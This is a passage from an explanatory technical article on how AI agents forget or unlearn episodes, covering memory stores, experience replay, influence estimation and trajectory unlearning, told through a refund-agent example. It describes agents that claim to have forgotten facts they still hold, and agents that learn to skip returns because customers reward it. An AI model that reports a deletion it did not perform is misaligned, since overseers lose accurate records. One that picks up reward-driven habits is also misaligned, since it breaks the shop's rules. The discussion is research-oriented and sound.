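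In most of the systems, a request to forget never changes what is already stored. Simple retrieval has no way to delete anything, so it saves the request as one more message. SimpleMem condenses each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them. LightMem updates its memory only after the conversation. If a supervisor told a refund agent with such a memory to forget the lamp case, the agent might only add a note that the supervisor had mentioned it.

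LangMem can delete facts, but it sometimes deletes more than the user asked for. With GPT-5.6-Luna, it kept only 20% of the unrelated facts and deleted a user's street address that no request had mentioned. The model with the full conversation in its prompt couldn't delete anything, but it often refused to recall unrelated facts. With the same setup, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed to recall an unrelated fact 81 times, and in 66 of those cases it said it didn't have the information.

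The systems were better at replacing a fact than forgetting one. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. But the old value usually remained in the store, and no system withheld it on more than 30.5% of indirect questions. If the same holds for rules, the agent could state the corrected version of G1 when asked about it but still retrieve the old version during a refund.

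The benchmark covers personal facts, not rules, and it doesn't test commands like OpenClaw's. Still, its results are a good reason not to treat an agent's claim that it has forgotten something as evidence of deletion. A developer could have the agent pass a deletion request to a purge command, show the user which entries the command would remove, and then report what it actually deleted.

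## When lessons are trained into the model's weights

The repairs described so far apply to text. Some developers also train an agent's model on the agent's own episodes, which changes the model's weights, the numbers in the neural network that determine its output. A lesson can then remain in the model after every rule, transcript and index entry that contained it is gone.

Suppose the shop trains the refund agent's model on episodes with five-star ratings. One of them is e6, in which the agent let a customer keep a dented kettle because the warehouse was closed. Afterwards the agent may refund a toaster without a return even if its rule store is empty. Deleting G3, the rule about refunding cheap items without a return, won't stop this, because the behavior no longer depends on anything in the prompt.

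### Experience replay

This kind of training is much older than language-model agents. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its weights to earn more. In 1992, Long-Ji Lin described experience replay, which lets the program learn from the same experience many times:

1. After each action, the software stores a transition: the situation *s*, the action *a*, the reward *r* and the next situation *s*′.
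2. It draws a random batch of transitions from this store, the replay buffer.
3. It adjusts the weights to reduce the network's prediction errors on that batch.
4. When the buffer is full, each new transition overwrites the oldest.

In many of these programs, the network predicts *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward to expect after action *a* in situation *s*. The prediction error for one transition is

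*r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *a*′ is the next action and γ, a number below 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

The buffer is a poor record of what the network has learned from, because the software overwrites old transitions while their effect remains in the weights. If the software draws a batch of 32 after every new transition, it uses each transition in about 32 updates before overwriting it. The number doesn't depend on the buffer's size, because a larger buffer lowers the chance of drawing a given transition each time but keeps it for longer.

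*Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the buffer's size as an effective half-life, meaning how long an experience stays available for training, not how long its effect lasts. If the refund agent's buffer held five episodes, e6 would push out e1, and an auditor who opened the buffer would find no trace of e1. Developers choose the size for performance rather than record-keeping. A million transitions had already become customary when *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay* (2017) showed that buffers can be too large as well as too small.

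Some episodes also count far more than others. *The Effects of Memory Replay in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes prioritized replay, which favours "surprising" experiences. In the usual version, the chance of drawing transition *i* is

*P*(*i*) = *pᵢ*^α / Σ*ₖ* *pₖ*^α

where *pᵢ* is the size of its latest prediction error and α sets how much the error matters. With α = 1, the software draws a transition with an error of 10 a hundred times as often as one with an error of 0.1. An unusual episode such as e6 could easily be among the favoured ones.

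Developers often add a correction that shrinks the updates from transitions the software draws too often. A full correction offsets the uneven sampling on average, but many developers phase it in during training. Counting how often the software drew an episode is therefore not enough to show how much that episode mattered.

### EvolveR: training on episodes that followed rules

Developers now also train language models on the models' own past attempts. *ExGRPO* (2025), for example, describes a method that reuses a model's earlier successes. *EvolveR* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *From Interactions to Principles*, also describes training an agent on its own attempts, but during those attempts the agent could consult rules it had distilled itself. The method is a cycle with two phases.

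In the offline phase, the weights don't change. The model reads each trajectory and writes a principle, which is advice if the attempt succeeded and a warning if it failed. If the store already has an equivalent principle, the software links the new trajectory to it, which is better record-keeping than in most designs. Each principle has a score:

(successes + 1) / (uses + 2)

A new principle starts with a score of 0.5, and the software periodically deletes principles that score below 0.3. Two uses without a success lower a new principle's score to 0.25, which is low enough for deletion.

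In the online phase, the agent answers questions and can look up three principles at a time. Each training step uses 1,024 trajectories, eight attempts at each of 128 questions. The reward depends mainly on whether the answer is correct. The weights are updated with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the average for its group of eight and less likely if it is below. Training skips the text of the principles, so the model learns to act as it did after reading them rather than to recite them. When Wu and colleagues included that text, the average score fell slightly, from 0.382 to 0.371.

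They tested the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on seven sets of questions:

| Version | Average share of exact answers |
|---|---|
| No training, no principles | 0.134 |
| Reinforcement learning without principles | 0.325 |
| EvolveR training, principles withheld during the test | 0.340 |
| Fine-tuning on successful attempts, with principles | 0.357 |
| EvolveR training, with principles | 0.382 |

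Withholding the principles lowered the trained agent's score by 0.042, so the text still mattered. It is harder to tell whether the weights had absorbed any of the principles. The trained agent scored slightly better without them than the agent that never had any, 0.340 against 0.325. But 0.325 is also the score of a separate system, Search-R1, so the difference may come from other parts of the training.

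When EvolveR deletes a principle, the trajectories that followed it have already changed the model's weights, and nothing reverses those updates. Wu and colleagues read 100 principles and judged 24% of the low-scoring ones and 8% of the high-scoring ones wrong or misleading. GRPO pushes the model away from failed attempts, but that wouldn't help with a rule like G3, whose episodes end in five-star ratings.

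A lesson in the weights is harder to handle than a written rule at every stage:

| Task | Rule in the store | Lesson in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Read it | Open the file | Infer it from the model's behaviour |
| Find its sources | Follow the links, if the software recorded them | Estimate each episode's effect on the model |
| Test its influence | Leave it out of the prompt | Train another model without the episode |
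| Remove it | Delete the entry and anything built on it | Retrain, or train the model to behave differently |

### Estimating the effect of one episode

The most direct way to measure an episode's effect is to retrain the model without it. One EvolveR training run took 39.4 hours on eight A100 processors, so retraining once for each of 100 episodes would take about 164 days on the same processors. Researchers therefore look for estimates that need only one training run.

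The classic estimate is the influence function. If *z* is one of *n* training examples, the effect of removing it on some behaviour *f* is approximately

(1/*n*) ∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*, θ)

- θ stands for the trained weights.
- *f*(θ) measures the behaviour, for example the log-probability that the agent refunds the toaster without a return.
- ℓ(*z*, θ) is the loss, which measures how badly the model fits example *z*.
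- ∇ marks a gradient, the list of how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes. The ᵀ turns that list on its side so that the product is a single number.
- *H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives of the average loss. It shows how firmly the training data as a whole hold the weights in place, and *H*⁻¹ is its inverse.

For example, suppose a model with a single weight learns to predict the size of a refund from five examples of $10, $20, $30, $40 and $100, and its loss is half the squared error. The best weight is the average, $40. For the $100 refund, ∇ℓ is 40 − 100 = −60. If *f* is the prediction itself, *H* and ∇*f* are both 1. The formula then gives an estimated change of −60/5, a drop of $12, if this refund is removed. The real drop is $15, from $40 to $25. The estimate is too small because the formula assumes a small change, and one example in five is a large share of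 the data.

Influence functions also assume that training reached a minimum of the loss on a fixed set of data. Large neural networks fit these assumptions badly. For a model with three billion weights, the matrix *H* would have 9 × 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) credits EK-FAC with making the method practical for language models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile and inaccurate on larger networks. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), the estimates can only weakly match the real effect of removing or reweighting examples.

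It isn't settled whether gradient methods beat a text search at tracing a model's outputs to its training data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) cites benchmarks on which BM25, a keyword-ranking formula, does better than these methods, and others on which it does worse.

TracIn is simpler because it needs no Hessian. It adds up what happened at each training step that used the example:

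TracIn(*z*) = Σ*ⱼ* η*ⱼ* ∇*f*(θ*ⱼ*) · ∇ℓ(*z*, θ*ⱼ*)

Here *j* runs over the steps whose batch included *z*, θ*ⱼ* denotes the weights at step *j*, and η*ⱼ* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. Each term estimates how much that use of *z* lowered *f*, so if training on e6 led the agent to skip returns, e6's total would be negative.

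TracIn can be used before training has finished, but it needs weights from different points during training. In practice, developers save only some of these checkpoints and add up the formula's terms for those. The formula assumes small, plain gradient steps, whereas most developers use optimizers such as Adam that rescale the step for each weight. It also leaves out how one step changes the effect of later ones.

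### Why reinforcement learning strains these estimates

Both methods assume that the data would have been the same without the example. In reinforcement learning, each update changes what the agent does, and so changes the data it learns from next. If training on e6 made the refund agent skip returns slightly more often, the next batch would contain more five-star episodes without returns, and the habit would reinforce itself as the rule about late parcels did. TracIn would credit most of the habit to the later episodes, even though those episodes might never have happened without e6.

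Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025; not the ClawMMU group) avoid this problem in *A Snapshot of Influence* by looking at one training round at a time. They studied PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that alternates between collecting a batch of experience and training on it. The batch is fixed within each round, so a version of TracIn can score each record. The most harmful records tended to be those in which the algorithm had rated an action wrongly, for example by scoring a poor move as better than average. This resembles e3, in which a language model approved a refund for a photo of the wrong lamp.

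Dropping harmful records let the agents match the performance of ordinary training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds. But the scores don't show how the final agent would have differed without a given record, and Hu and colleagues leave that as an open problem.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, which includes several of the same researchers, take it up. They define an experience's influence as the change in *f* if the trainer had skipped it in one particular batch and then repeated everything afterwards, including the collection of new data. To estimate this without retraining, they start with the immediate change in the weights,

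Δ = (η/*b*) ∇ℓ(*z*, θ)

where *b* is the batch size, and carry it through each later step:

new Δ = *A*Δ + *B*Δ₀

*A* describes how the step shrinks or amplifies the existing change. Δ₀ is the change at the start of the current round, when the agent collected its data. *B* describes how the shift in the data that Δ₀ causes alters the step.

To test the estimates, Liu and colleagues removed groups of experiences from the training of two simulated robots and retrained the robots with newly collected data. They then compared the predicted ranking of the effects with the actual ranking, using a correlation where 1 means perfect agreement.

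| Method | Ant robot | HalfCheetah robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF without the *B* term | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Full RL-IF | 0.19 | 0.22 |

A correlation of about 0.2 is far too low to trace a harmful habit to a particular episode, but it is still useful for filtering data, where errors on individual experiences partly cancel out. Dropping the experiences with the worst scores let agents match ordinary training with 42.8% fewer rollouts on average across six tasks.

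The *B* term made almost no difference, so changes in later data hardly mattered in this test. But the test covered only two rounds, which gave a habit little time to reinforce itself, and Liu and colleagues say the result may not hold everywhere. An agent whose customers reward its mistakes for months seems a likely exception.

In *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied agents with replay buffers. Their software assigns each group of experiences a random half of the network and switches that half off whenever it trains on the group. Later it can run just that half to estimate how the agent would behave without the group. For a simulated humanoid, with experiences in groups of 5,000, this took about a day, compared with an estimated 462 days to retrain the agent once for each group. Retraining once for each experience would take 5,000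 times as long.

In the two worst of ten runs with a hopping robot, removing the influence of the most harmful group of experiences raised the average score from about 1,000 to over 3,000. Some of that gain may be luck, because the software tried many halves and kept the best. The group can also still affect the half that wasn't trained on it, because that half learned from later experiences that the group may have helped produce. Developers also have to build the method in before training starts.

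Hiraoka and colleagues also found that the earliest experiences increasingly influenced the network's reward predictions as training went on. A company that kept records only of recent training could therefore miss some of the most important episodes.

### Removing an episode from the weights

According to the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), exact unlearning requires the same distribution of weights as training without the data. The reliable way to meet that standard is to retrain the model without the data. Passing a list of test prompts does not meet it.

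Retraining doesn't have to start from the beginning. If the trainer first used e6 at step 900 of 1,000, the shop can restore the checkpoint from just before that step and repeat the last 100 steps without e6. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent's running session, keeping everything from before the unwanted text arrived and replaying only what came after.

A retrained agent can collect new experience in a simulator, but a shop can't rerun last month's customer conversations. The shop could reuse its other recorded episodes, though some of them may show the habit that e6 taught. Even careful retraining therefore wouldn't necessarily produce the agent that would have existed without e6.

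Approximate methods adjust the trained model instead. *Reinforcement Unlearning* (2023) aimed to make agents forget whole environments, and *TrajDeleter* (2024) aimed to make them forget individual trajectories. One baseline in *TrajDeleter* gives the unwanted trajectories random rewards and continues training, which can make the agent unstable.

Shi and Wang (2026), in *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents*, add the unwanted trajectory to a group of new attempts and give it a lower reward than any of them. Suppose four new attempts each earn 10 and the unwanted trajectory gets 9.9. Ordinary GRPO would give the unwanted trajectory a signal of −2.0 and each new attempt a signal of 0.5, although none of the four did better than the others. Shi and Wang's method, GiRPO, compares the four attempts only with each other, so each gets 0, and limits the unwanted trajectory's penalty to −0.1.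 Repeated small penalties then move the model away from the trajectory without disturbing the rest of its training.

They tested it on 650 household cleaning tasks in ALFWorld, with one unwanted trajectory for each:

| Method | Repeated the unwanted trajectory exactly | Similarity to it, as judged by a model | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 33.9% | 83.0% | 91.5% |
| Gradient ascent (train the model to fit the trajectory worse) | 0.2% | 13.4% | 0.9% |
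| More ordinary GRPO training | 23.4% | 83.0% | 92.2% |
| GiRPO | 1.4% | 60.5% | 88.4% |

Gradient ascent removed the trajectories by ruining the agent. GiRPO did much better, though the agent still exactly reproduced an average of 9 of the 595 unwanted trajectories that had completed their task. GiRPO was less effective when the unwanted trajectories were 100 examples scattered across all six types of task, which is closer to the problem of removing e6. Exact repeats fell from 19.0% to 6.7%, but similarity fell only from 75.4% to 70.4%.

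Exact repetition is a lenient test, because an agent can pass it by changing one action. Shi and Wang give the example of a poisoned trajectory in which the agent runs a microwave in the middle of an unrelated task. An agent that ran the microwave one step later would count as having forgotten the trajectory. They also didn't compare their model with one trained without the unwanted trajectories, so the experiment shows that GiRPO suppresses a behaviour but doesn't establish whether it removes an episode's influence.

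### Cleaning memory and weights together

If the shop deletes G3 from the memory store but leaves the habit in the weights, the agent will keep skipping returns, and a model may write G3 again from the new episodes. The agent will also follow G3 if the shop retrains the model but leaves the rule in the memory store, and the resulting episodes may enter the next training run. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, call this backflow.

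One method cleans the memory before updating the weights, so that the model doesn't learn from leftover copies. It blocks the unwanted entries from retrieval, follows recorded links to the items built on them, and keeps items that other entries still support. It then trains the model to respond to the unwanted questions like an untrained, randomly initialized network, while continuing normal training on the rest.

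The researchers tested this on a medical model that had to forget 100 exam questions. To test privacy, they ran an attack that used the model's loss to predict whether a question had been in its training data. A score of 0.5 means the attack does no better than chance.

| What the method cleaned | Accuracy on the forgotten questions | Attack score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 0.637 |
| Memory only | 85.7% | 0.621 |
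| Weights only | 74.3% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 0.552 |

Cleaning both worked best, but some information remained, because the attack still did slightly better than guessing. In a separate test of the memory, accuracy on the forgotten questions fell from 78% to 14%, but on another set of questions it fell only to 30%.

The 73% may not reflect leakage. The same model answered 78% of this benchmark's questions without any memory, so it could probably answer many of the forgotten ones from general medical knowledge. Wang and colleagues tested the method on exam questions rather than episodes, so their results don't show whether it would remove a habit such as skipping returns.

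Xu and colleagues recommend checking that removal lasts through later updates and interactions. The shop should therefore test the toaster refund right after the repair, and again after the next consolidation and the next training run.

### What a training log has to hold

Neither attribution nor removal is possible if nobody knows which episodes the trainer used. A useful log would include:

| Entry | Why it matters |
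|---|---|
| Each episode's identifier and every step that used it | Shows which model versions the episode could have affected, and where to restart |
| The exact text the trainer received, and which parts it skipped | Gradient methods need it to calculate the episode's effect |
| The reward, who or what judged it, and the other attempts in the group | In GRPO, the same episode can have a positive or negative effect depending on its group |
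| Sampling probabilities and corrections | Show how much each use counted |
| The rules in the prompt and the model version that acted | Connect a later episode to the rules and training that shaped it |
| Checkpoints, optimizer state, learning rates, batch order, random seeds and code version | Allow developers to estimate effects or repeat the training |

Storing a 16-byte identifier for each of the 1,024 trajectories in one EvolveR step would take only about 16 kilobytes. A checkpoint of a model with three billion parameters takes up about 6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving 1,000 checkpoints would require about 6 terabytes, plus more for the optimizer's state. A developer could instead save one every 50 steps and repeat at most 49 extra steps when removing an episode, though TracIn's estimates would be rougher.

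The log also has to remain usable after an episode is deleted. If a customer asks the shop to delete e6, the logged identifier would still show which training steps used it, and the shop could go back to an earlier checkpoint. But the shop could no longer calculate the episode's gradient, so it would have to make any estimate of the episode's effect before deleting it. If the shop never logged the identifiers, it could still be sure of removing e6 from the model by returning to a version from before the day of the episode, but it would lose everything the model has learned since.
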